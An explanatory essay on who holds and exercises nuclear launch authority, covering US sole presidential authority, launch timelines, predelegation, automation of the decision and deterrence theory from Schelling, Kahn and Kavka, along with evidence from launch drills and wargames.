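# Human authority over nuclear launch: deterrence theory, launch exercises and the automation of the decision

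## Who has to act before a nuclear weapon is launched?

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and each needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond and get an order to the people who can fire. The people, procedures and equipment that do this, including satellites, radars and radio links, are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version consists of about 250 separate systems, according to one estimate in the *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper from the Congressional Research Service.

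Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons, as distinct from the physical ability to fire them. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) point out in *The Finger on the Button*, a survey of all nine nuclear states, that in most of them, perhaps all, different people hold the two. A president, for example, can order a launch but relies on missile officers to carry it out, and those officers have no right to turn their keys without an order.

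### Sole authority in the United States

This section focuses on the United States because it has published more about its arrangements than most nuclear states. Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must obey only legal orders, but according to the same paper, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Accounts differ on whether the order passes through the secretary of defence. A Pentagon policy official told the Senate in 2017 that it does, while William Perry, a former secretary of defence, said that it can go straight to commanders. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the secretary has no veto in either case.

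The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on generals. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". A National Security Council paper made this formal policy in 1948. The bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off, and President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. Today, defenders of sole authority usually give almost the opposite reason, that one person can decide fast enough to retaliate before incoming missiles land.

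### From detection to launch

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedures, published a minute-by-minute estimate of how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack. The table follows Blair (2019), *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, which is an expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule. The last column separates steps where somebody has to judge what to do from steps where somebody has to carry out what the procedure prescribes.

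| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and alert warning centres | None |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America | Choice |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers | Choice |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response | Choice |
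| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; the president deliberates and decides | Choice |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity with a code | Action |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command centre formats the order and transmits it | Action |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order; land-based crews target and unlock their missiles and send the launch signal | Action |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | None |
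| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | None |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire | Action |

An officer at an "action" step can still refuse, but the procedure requires the officer only to confirm that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise.

The early steps involve more discretion than the table shows. American practice requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radars, so that a single fault cannot look like an attack. But this requirement does not bind the president. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation, thinks a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president short of time could order a launch before the radars have provided any data. Officers also decide whom to call and when.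 Two former officials told Knight-Boyle that advisers normally join the conference before the president, but that commanders would probably bring in the president at once in a massive surprise attack.

A military aide with a briefcase, the "football", always stays close to the president. The briefcase holds a book of prepared strike options, which staff cut down to a short menu after President Carter complained that the war plans were too dense to use in a hurry. The president can pick an option, ask planners for a new one if time allows, or do nothing. A separate card, the "biscuit", carries the code that proves the president's identity, but the code does not unlock any missile.

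Estimates of the time left for the decision vary a good deal. Blair's schedule gives the president about seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports a common estimate of less than ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, puts it at two to three minutes at best, after allowing time for officers to confirm that the attack is real and for the launch itself. Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, subtracts the time needed to launch from the flight time. The launch process takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything before it, including detection.

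All these figures are for missiles that take about thirty minutes to arrive from Russia. A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast might take half that time and, on Blair's schedule, would land before the president had finished deciding.

The command centre turns the decision into a launch order, an emergency action message of about 150 characters. It specifies the strike plan and launch time, and includes codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.

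Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. Lewis and Tertrais, citing Blair, write that in some circumstances a single crew can launch all fifty. A submarine launch reportedly needs four officers, including the captain. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, although bombers can turn back after take-off.

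A president can also start this process with no attack under way, since the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The order would go through the same steps. Without an incoming attack to set a deadline, advisers would have time to object, but they would still have no power to stop the order.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. A lock or a second signature makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it can also fail and block an authorised one. Military writers call the "always" half "positive control" and the "never" half "negative control".

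The voting rule for missile crews is a compromise between preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring retaliation. The normal procedure needs two crews, so one rogue crew cannot start a war. Since no more than two are needed, the force can still retaliate if an attacker destroys some of the control centres or a few officers refuse.

States also differ in who can decide to launch. Scholars who follow Feaver call control "assertive" when it stays with the political leadership and "delegative" when it passes down to commanders. As Lewis and Tertrais summarise their account, a state moves between the two depending on how quickly it thinks it must be able to fire and how well its politicians and soldiers get along.

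Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower used it because the United States had almost no early warning in the 1950s and no efficient way to get an order from the president to the forces. In April 1956 he allowed air-defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that also let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to contact the president or could not reach him.

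Eisenhower's successors inherited the arrangement and worried about it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander facing a large Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place. As late as 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whether or not China had taken part. President Johnson revised the orders that October, after every adviser at a meeting urged him to.

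Much of the record is still secret, but the last formal predelegation that Knight-Boyle could identify ended in 1992. It had let the commander of North American air defence use low-yield defensive weapons over the United States and Canada after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. A former head of Strategic Command told her that officials had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications made that conclusion easier to act on.

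Two other safeguards mainly serve the "never" side. One is the two-person rule, under which no one can carry out a critical step alone. In its simplest form, two officers must turn keys or enter codes together. Some states instead place a verifying officer beside the one who gives the order, or run separate chains of command, for example one for missiles and another for warheads.

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began installing them in the 1960s. Submarines were the last to get them, and until about 1997 their crews were technically able to fire without a code from outside, although they had no authority to do so. Until then, the Navy relied on the two-person rule and the crews' discipline to prevent an unauthorized launch.

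### Launch on warning and second strike

Most of the time pressure in Blair's timeline comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the weapons land. Its purpose is to use land-based missiles and the command system before the attack can destroy them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this "launch under attack", while Hays uses that phrase only for a launch after the first explosions.

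The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and then retaliate with whatever has survived. This is called a second strike, and submarines matter most to it because an attacker cannot easily find them. American policy permits either course. Dumbacher stresses in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration said in 2022 that the country need not rely on doing so. The government deliberately leaves unclear what it would do.

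Critics of launch on warning point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) documents that some of these critics worked inside the government. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, that nobody is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that an adversary is easier to deter if it has to plan for a prompt response. The two sides disagree partly about weapons and partly about whether a president with a few minutes and a list of strike options would feel free to wait.

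### Britain, Russia and France

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and only the prime minister can authorise their use. Since 1972 each prime minister has written a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four submarines, with instructions in case all communication with home is lost. The options put to past prime ministers reportedly included firing, not firing, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The prime minister therefore makes the political decision long before any attack, without knowing what the war will be about. According to Hays, there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Britain also does not use permissive action links to lock its weapons. Its defence ministry argued in 2007 that such locks are not relevant because a submarine launch needs so many people acting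 together.

In Russia, official doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly help to prepare the authorisation, but Lewis and Tertrais wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether either could block it. Russia also has Perimeter, a last-resort Soviet-era system for passing on launch orders if contact with the leadership is lost.

The French president needs no one's consent either. But a separate security chain, which usually includes a special gendarmerie unit, checks that the order comes from the legitimate authority and that the forces carry out that order and no other.

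### Human in, on and out of the loop

Missile-warning systems already use rule-based software to recognise a launch from sensor data, and human operators then check the result (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). Three phrases describe how much a machine may do beyond that.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot be used until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

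The practical difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is what happens when that person does nothing. If the president could not be reached, a system that needed presidential approval would not launch, but one designed to launch unless the president cancelled would.

By these definitions, the American launch sequence has more than one human in the loop, because the president gives the order and the crews turn the keys. Strategic Command said in 2025 that a human would remain in the loop. But the phrase covers a wide range of cases. It includes a British commander who opens a letter from a dead prime minister and fires. It also includes the American officers who would have carried out the "automatic" response of the 1960s, which relied entirely on people following standing orders.

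## Why does deterrence theory treat the human decision as a problem?

When a British submarine commander opens a letter of last resort, the attack the missiles were meant to prevent has already happened, and firing them would not save anyone at home. An American president who learns of incoming missiles is in much the same position, because a launch cannot stop warheads already in flight. Deterrence depends on such people retaliating anyway, or at least on adversaries expecting them to.

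A threat's credibility is the degree to which an adversary believes that the state would carry it out. Nuclear threats have an unusual credibility problem. As *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) describes it, using the weapons would be suicidal and irrational, yet the threat to use them supposedly keeps the peace.

### A game with two moves

The problem is easiest to see as a game. An attacker decides whether to launch an all-out nuclear attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to retaliate. The scores below are invented, and for now only their order matters.

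| Outcome | Attacker's score | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +1 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −99 | −101 |

Retaliating leaves the defender slightly worse off, because the attacker may fire its remaining weapons in reply and because fallout and a ruined world economy would make life harder for the survivors.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting from the last move. At that point the defender gets −101 if it retaliates and −100 if it does nothing, so it does nothing. The attacker can work this out in advance. It expects +1 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it attacks. A promise to retaliate doesn't change this result, because nothing in the game makes the defender keep it.

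The game has another stable outcome, in which the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker therefore holds back. It is stable because neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Game theorists usually reject this outcome because the defender would not want to retaliate once attacked. They call a solution "subgame perfect" if every player would still want to follow their plan at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach.

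All of this depends on a difference of one point in the defender's score. If retaliating were worth −99 instead of −101, the attacker would hold back. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, mentions two reasons a defender might have to retaliate: it would punish the leaders responsible, and it would stop them from dominating the postwar world. It might also destroy weapons that the attacker has not yet fired. Kavka thought that the deaths of millions of innocent people outweighed such reasons, but a leader who had just lost most of a country might disagree, and an adversary can only guess whether they would.

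### Removing the choice

One way to make the threat believable is to give up the option of not carrying it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made this idea central to the study of deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A step that removes or limits the threatener's later choice for this purpose is called a commitment device. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. In the two-move game, a perfect device would remove the defender's option of doing nothing, and the attacker would have to choose between payoffs of 0 and −99.

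Real devices are less absolute. In the university lecture *Credible Commitments*, Slantchev compares a deterrent threat to a trip wire, which the defender sets up once and the opponent then chooses whether to trip. The American garrison in West Berlin was the standard Cold War example. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed thousands of Americans, and a president could hardly have stayed out of the war that followed. Predelegation can have a similar effect, because an enemy gains less by killing the president if commanders already have permission to fire.

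The familiar illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer, but if both do this at the same moment, both die.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a device that could destroy all human life, buried deep underground and wired to a computer with sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. Nobody would have to decide anything after the attack, so the credibility problem would disappear.

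Kahn thought that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. His machine met most of these criteria, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. Any deterrent may fail, and if this one did, it would kill everybody without anyone having a chance to intervene. Kahn reported that almost everyone he described it to also rejected it, except some scientists and engineers, whose interest worried him.

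In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the doomsday machine fails for another reason. The Soviet Union has built it but not yet announced it, so it deters nobody. Barash (2020), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, uses the film's deranged General Ripper to illustrate the credibility gap. Ripper overcomes it by sending his bombers to attack without the president's permission.

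### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's other answer was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. He pictured two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But either can step closer to the edge, or dance on loose gravel, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the resulting contest in risk-taking is known as brinkmanship. According to Weiner (2023), American military strategy and standard textbooks usually use Schelling's phrase to describe deterrence itself.

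Suppose one government would accept up to a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war to get its way over a disputed city, and its rival would accept only 2 per cent. The first government can take steps that raise the risk to 2.5 per cent, and the rival should then concede. Neither has to threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, a threat nobody would believe. But the risk has to be real for this to work, so if the rival were slow to concede, about one such crisis in forty would end in nuclear war.

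Two political scientists at Brown University, Pauly and McDermott, discuss the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case of this kind. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba created a risk that American and Soviet ships would fire on each other. Two incidents then occurred that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had planned. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The American fighters that took off in response to the first incident carried nuclear-armed missiles, as was standard procedure during an alert. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, as the theory predicts for the side less willing to run the risk. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so fear of losing control was not Khrushchev's only reason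 to settle.

### Pretending to be mad

If a rational leader would not retaliate, appearing irrational may help a leader deter an attack. Schelling observed that a state trying to deter others does not always benefit from seeming "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control". President Nixon tried to use this idea against North Vietnam. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in a memoir that Nixon called it the "Madman theory" and expected the North Vietnamese to ask for peace soon after hearing that he was obsessed with communism and had his hand on the nuclear button.

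The phrase rests on Haldeman's memory, but Nixon's actions fit it. In October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons to circle near Soviet airspace. He also told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to shake his head in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador and say that Nixon was "out of control".

Nixon's pretense did not work. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior Vietnamese diplomat, said in a 1994 interview that his government had seen what Nixon was doing. The United States was withdrawing its troops step by step, so its "stick" was getting smaller whatever the president pretended. The Soviet ambassador concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader.

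Feigned madness has a second weakness, even if the acting is perfect. A threat has to come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it complies, and nobody would trust that assurance from a leader who seems truly mad.

### Is it rational, or right, to carry out the threat?

Strategists had asked how to make a nuclear threat believable. Kavka asked whether a good and rational person could sincerely make one at all.

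He described a Special Deterrent Situation, in which a defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. That intention would very likely deter the attack. The threatened harm is enormous, but roughly equal to or smaller than the harm prevented. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

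Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions. The first is that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. Forming the intention will probably save millions of people, and if it works, the defender never has to act on it.

The second is that a rational and good person cannot form this intention, though a vengeful person could. A person's intentions have to fit their reasons for acting. Someone who knows they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate can say "I will retaliate" and try to mean it, but cannot rationally plan to do it.

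A third consequence is that a good person might be right to become a worse one, for example through re-education that taught him to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka connected this to the commitment devices of strategists, who had suggested handing the retaliation to zealots or to a machine. A defender who had neither could corrupt himself so that he would later be willing to retaliate.

A defender could simply bluff, and Kavka agreed that this would often work, so true Special Deterrent Situations were probably rare. But he noted that a bluff may leak, especially from a group that makes decisions together, and that a defender could try to form the real intention, keeping the bluff as a fallback in case that attempt failed. How hard it is to bluff depends a good deal on the command system. A British prime minister can write "do not fire" in a letter of last resort and tell nobody.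 A government that trained hundreds of officers to launch, but never intended to let them, would find its bluff much harder to hide.

Kavka also considered a country that already has people willing to retaliate. If their willingness prevents a catastrophe, it may be wrong to reform them, even though they are prepared to do something terrible.

Philosophers disagreed about whether and where the argument goes wrong. Anthony Kenny reasoned that since it would be wrong to kill millions of innocent people in retaliation, it is also wrong to intend to. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), rejected the link between intention and act that both relied on, holding that it could be right to form the intention and still wrong to fulfil it. He added that forming it might be wrong for other reasons,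 such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed, and that most cases of deterrence involve no paradox.

Gauthier's 1984 paper "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" is the most direct challenge to the two-move game. He imagined a country that most wants no nuclear strikes at all and, failing that, as few as possible. In an illustrative case, peace has a value of 1, suffering an attack without retaliating 0.2, and retaliating after an attack 0. If a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of being attacked from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the country's expected value is 0.98 with the intention and 0.84 without it. More generally, the intention is worth having if the proportion by which it reduces the risk of attack is greater than the value of suffering an attack without retaliating. Here the reduction is 90 per cent, or 0.9, well above 0.2.

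The difficulty arises in the 2 per cent of cases where deterrence fails, because retaliation is then worth 0 and restraint 0.2. Gauthier replied that the country should judge the whole policy and not each act separately. A rational agent who adopted the policy for good reasons, knowing that it might fail, still has those reasons when it does. Brams and Kilgour objected that this calculation makes sense only if some prior commitment, such as a trip wire or a doomsday machine, guarantees retaliation.

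Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he used the example of two farmers who would each gain from helping the other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he plans to move to Florida straight after the harvest, so once he has received help he has no selfish reason to return it. But his neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely promises to return the favour. Gauthier argued that the farmer can rationally make and keep this promise, because even after returning the help he is better off than if he had never made the bargain.

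A failed threat does not pass this test. A country that retaliates after an attack is worse off than if it had never made the threat, at least if the attack would have come anyway. So Gauthier kept his defence of promises but gave up his defence of carrying out failed threats, which was the best-known argument that retaliation is rational. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh found problems in both versions of Gauthier's theory and proposed his own.

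### Does chance remove the human choice?

Pauly and McDermott argued in a 2023 article in *International Security* that Schelling's threat of a shared risk does not avoid these puzzles, even though a leader can run a risk of war without intending one. An accident may bring down an aircraft or sink a ship, but somebody still has to decide to respond with nuclear weapons. Even a nuclear weapon fired by mistake would not cause a nuclear war unless the other side fired back. They redrew Schelling's cliff as a series of ledges, where a climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured but still able to climb back up.

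The political scientist Robert Powell raised a related objection in 1985. If leaders are rational and remain in control, none of them will take the final step, so there is no real risk for anyone to manipulate. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders are not reliably rational. They may panic, misread the enemy, want revenge or feel humiliated. Each side knows this about the other, and the fear of what a particular person might choose gives a nuclear threat its force.

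They distinguish three sources of risk. Accidents create situations in which someone might choose badly. Leaders may lose control of themselves. They may also lose control of other people, such as commanders with predelegated authority or an enemy who responds to a limited attack. Their example of a disobedient commander is Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bomber force in the Second World War. In September 1944 his superior told him to concentrate on oil and transport targets, but Harris went on bombing German cities.

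Some officials have deliberately used the fear of human emotion as a deterrent. In 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would "demand vengeance". Baker suggested that the government might not be able to resist that demand, rather than arguing that retaliation would be in America's interest.

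Pauly and McDermott conclude that crises are more dangerous than the older theory implies. They recommend ending launch on warning, limiting any leader's power to order a launch alone and requiring two people at every step of the decision. McDermott (2026) later applies similar findings to dominant leaders and warns that artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles may put them under more time pressure.

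In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on the academic forum H-Diplo, Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) debated the 2023 article. Marika Landau-Wells pointed out that a threat works only through what its target believes. If the target realises that an enemy can still hold back after an accident, the risk of accidents will frighten it less. An enemy who might act out of rage is more frightening. She cited seven experiments in which people who could respond on reflex tended to escalate when they felt that another player had wronged them. A laboratory game is very different from nuclear war, but the finding bears directly on the last move of the two-move game, because people do not always ask what they would gain by retaliating.

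Joshua Rovner suggested that brinkmanship might be neither very useful nor very dangerous. He doubted that it gives anyone much leverage. Leaders tend to think that their adversaries are more united and competent than they are, so they are slow to believe that a rival has lost control of himself or his generals. Rovner also found it hard to name cases where such threats had succeeded. But the threats had not led to nuclear war in almost eight decades either. Leaders who were aggressive with other weapons became cautious with nuclear ones, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do.

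Janice Gross Stein added that leaders may not know their own preferences until they have to choose. She quoted an early paper in which Schelling wrote of the adversary that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves". Pauly and McDermott's criticism of Schelling therefore seems a little unfair, because he had already seen that a leader's own behaviour was uncertain, and their list of risks takes panic, madness and misjudgement from his book. They mainly add the psychology that might explain when leaders behave in these ways.

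In their reply, Pauly and McDermott accepted that the overall effect of emotion on brinkmanship was unclear. They built their theory by deduction and illustrated it with historical examples. There are few cases to test it on, since there has been one nuclear war and, by their count, about twenty nuclear crises.

### How likely does retaliation have to be?

Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose that an attacker gains G if the defender does not retaliate and loses L if it does, and let p be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. On average the attacker can expect:

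(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). In the two-move game, G is 1 and L is 99, so the threshold is 1/100. The attacker expects to gain from an attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent.

A rather unreliable chain of people and machines could exceed that threshold. Suppose the defender's forces have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, its launch order a 90 per cent chance of getting through and its crews a 90 per cent chance of obeying, but its very reluctant leader has only a 5 per cent chance of giving the order. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 3.6 per cent, more than three times the threshold.

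McGeorge Bundy, who had warned Kennedy about predelegation in 1961, defended a view of this kind in the 1980s and called it "existential deterrence". He argued that nuclear weapons deter mainly because they exist and could survive an attack. Nobody can be sure what would happen after a first strike, and that uncertainty is frightening enough to deter an attack without elaborate war plans or declarations about when the weapons would be used.

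In the two-move game, p is zero because the attacker is assumed to know exactly what the defender wants and that the defender is rational. Existential deterrence rejects this assumption, because no government knows these things about a real leader. Leaving the decision to a human makes the threat doubtful, but it also prevents an attacker from ruling out retaliation.

If Bundy was right, a country with submarines that an enemy cannot find has little need for a doomsday machine, an apparently mad president or a decision within ten minutes. The argument is less reassuring for a country whose forces or command system an enemy might destroy in a first strike, because p would then be low however determined its leader was.

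Pauly and McDermott object that the existence of weapons does not by itself create a risk of war, since a person still has to use them. Bundy's view can easily accommodate this objection, because the attacker's doubt is partly about what a person will do.

### Where the calculation misleads

The 1 per cent threshold applies to an all-out attack on a nuclear-armed country by an enemy that would otherwise be left in peace. The threshold can be very different in other situations.

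Defending an ally is harder, because an American president whose own cities are intact has far more to lose by retaliating than one whose cities are already in ruins. Schwartz and Horowitz recall in *Out of the Loop* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, that President Charles de Gaulle of France questioned whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". In the game, the defender would lose something like 100 points by retaliating, instead of one. The attacker's threshold may still be low, but p is low too.

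Reassuring allies also takes a more certain threat of retaliation than deterring enemies does. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Much of NATO's effort to make its threats credible makes more sense as an attempt to reassure its own members.

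An attacker has less to lose from a limited strike. Suppose a state fires one small nuclear weapon on a battlefield, hoping to gain 1, and expects to lose only 3 if the defender responds. The probability of a response needed to deter the strike rises to 25 per cent. A nuclear response also becomes less likely, because the defender still has almost everything to lose by escalating. According to Stein, American officials let it be known during the war in Ukraine that they would answer Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon with severe conventional force. That threat was smaller than a nuclear one and easier to believe.

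Misperception can do more damage than either. The calculation assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing, but a government that wrongly believes it is about to be attacked may expect to lose a great deal by waiting. If S is the loss it expects from holding back, the threshold becomes (G + S)/(G + L). If G is still 1 and L is still 99, and the government sees an even chance of suffering a strike that would inflict a loss of 100, then S is 50. The threshold rises from 1 per cent to 51 per cent, and a threat that seemed more than sufficient no longer deters. Making retaliation look more certain may even make matters worse if the other side mistakes the preparations for the start of an attack.

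Finally, some leaders may not make this kind of calculation, or may give great weight to things it leaves out, such as honour or their place in history. Pauly and McDermott quote a remark that General Hideki Tojo made in 1941, before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor: "Sometimes a man has to jump, with his eyes closed". The United States was almost certain to fight back. Japan's leaders knew that they were taking a tremendous risk, but they also believed that the attack was their best chance of survival.

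## Do leaders give the order in exercises?

No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how likely its leader would be to retaliate. The closest evidence comes from drills in which an official stands in for the president, and from wargames, in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict. In some of these exercises players almost never used nuclear weapons, while in others most did.

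### Stand-in presidents and real ones

Barry Walrath flew the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 from which an American president could direct a nuclear war. Its crew trained for this constantly in drills code-named Silver Dollar, in which an official from the Pentagon or the White House played the president. Once the plane was in the air, the official received a briefing on a crisis that soon turned into an all-out nuclear exchange, and the crew then asked for a launch order.

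"No one would ever press the button," Walrath recalled in a Washington Post article, also published in the Star Tribune, by Garrett Graff, who has written a book on the government's doomsday plans. The stand-ins knew that nothing would happen, but the drill "just seemed too real". They always waited at least until missiles had hit the United States, and often ordered nothing at all. Walrath came to doubt that his country would ever launch, and he wondered whether the Soviets would have felt differently if they had known.

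This is one pilot's recollection, and the article gives no count of the drills. It also mixes two kinds of behaviour. A stand-in who waits for the missiles to land and then retaliates has rejected launch on warning, as critics of that policy would advise, but has still ordered a second strike. Only the stand-ins who never responded would make the American threat empty. Walrath said that this "wasn't unusual", which could mean a fifth of the drills or most of them.

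By tradition, presidents did not play themselves in launch exercises. A president who did would have shown everyone present how he might respond to a real attack, and if word got out that he had hesitated, the deterrent threat would have lost credibility. But presidents did sit in on exercises, and some of their reactions are on record.

In May 1969 Nixon flew aboard the airborne command post while his staff took him through the American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Haldeman wrote in his diary that night that Nixon "obviously worries about the lightly tossed-about millions of deaths". Kissinger said privately, "If that's all there is, he won't do it." The SIOP was a plan for all-out war, and Kissinger's "if" left open whether Nixon would order a smaller strike. Five months later Nixon ordered his "madman" bomber flights.

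Reagan long put off his own SIOP exercise, saying that there was little point in practising nuclear war. He finally sat through one in the autumn of 1983. That autumn he also watched *The Day After*, a television film about the people of Lawrence, Kansas, after a nuclear attack, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Graff credits the exercise and the film with softening Reagan's language about the Soviet Union, but they came so close together that it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed. Reagan had not abandoned deterrence, since he wrote in the same diary entry that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent".

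James Callaghan, Britain's prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have ordered a strike if he had thought it necessary. In the same remarks, he spoke of "terrible doubts" about doing so and said that if he had pressed the button and survived, "I could never, ever have forgiven myself." People often quote that line as evidence that he would not have fired, but the full remarks show that he expected to feel guilt and was prepared to launch anyway.

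Other leaders also combined dread of nuclear war with readiness for it. Eisenhower told his advisers in January 1956 that a nuclear war might send humanity back to bows and arrows, and three months later he approved giving air-defence units advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev said he could not sleep for several days after his first nuclear briefing, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", but he later put missiles in Cuba. President François Mitterrand of France doubted that any French leader would have launched.

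None of this is strong evidence about what these men would have done, because leaders have reason to hide any doubts while in office and to sound humane once they retire. Still, the remarks make it hard to believe that leaders found the decision easy or that strategists could take a launch order for granted.

### Would players start a nuclear war?

The largest set of government records comes from wargames that the United States held between 1958 and 1972. Reid Pauly studied 26 of these games. The players included senior political and military leaders, and their imagined opponents included countries with and without nuclear weapons. Players reportedly used nuclear weapons in only two of the games.

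After each game the players discussed why they had acted as they did. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) searched the records of the games for five kinds of reason against using nuclear weapons. The most common was fear of nuclear retaliation, raised in twelve games. Players in nine games said that nuclear weapons were unnecessary or less useful than conventional ones, and players in eight worried about their country's reputation. Ethical objections appeared in three games, and fear of setting a precedent in one.

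In *Article Review 120* for H-Diplo, Jan Ludvik (2019), a political scientist at Charles University in Prague, praised the study's use of wargame records but found it hard to tell how surprising the restraint was. Pauly's appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that game was about a NATO war with the Soviet bloc, a decision not to use nuclear weapons would be informative. If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected players to use them.

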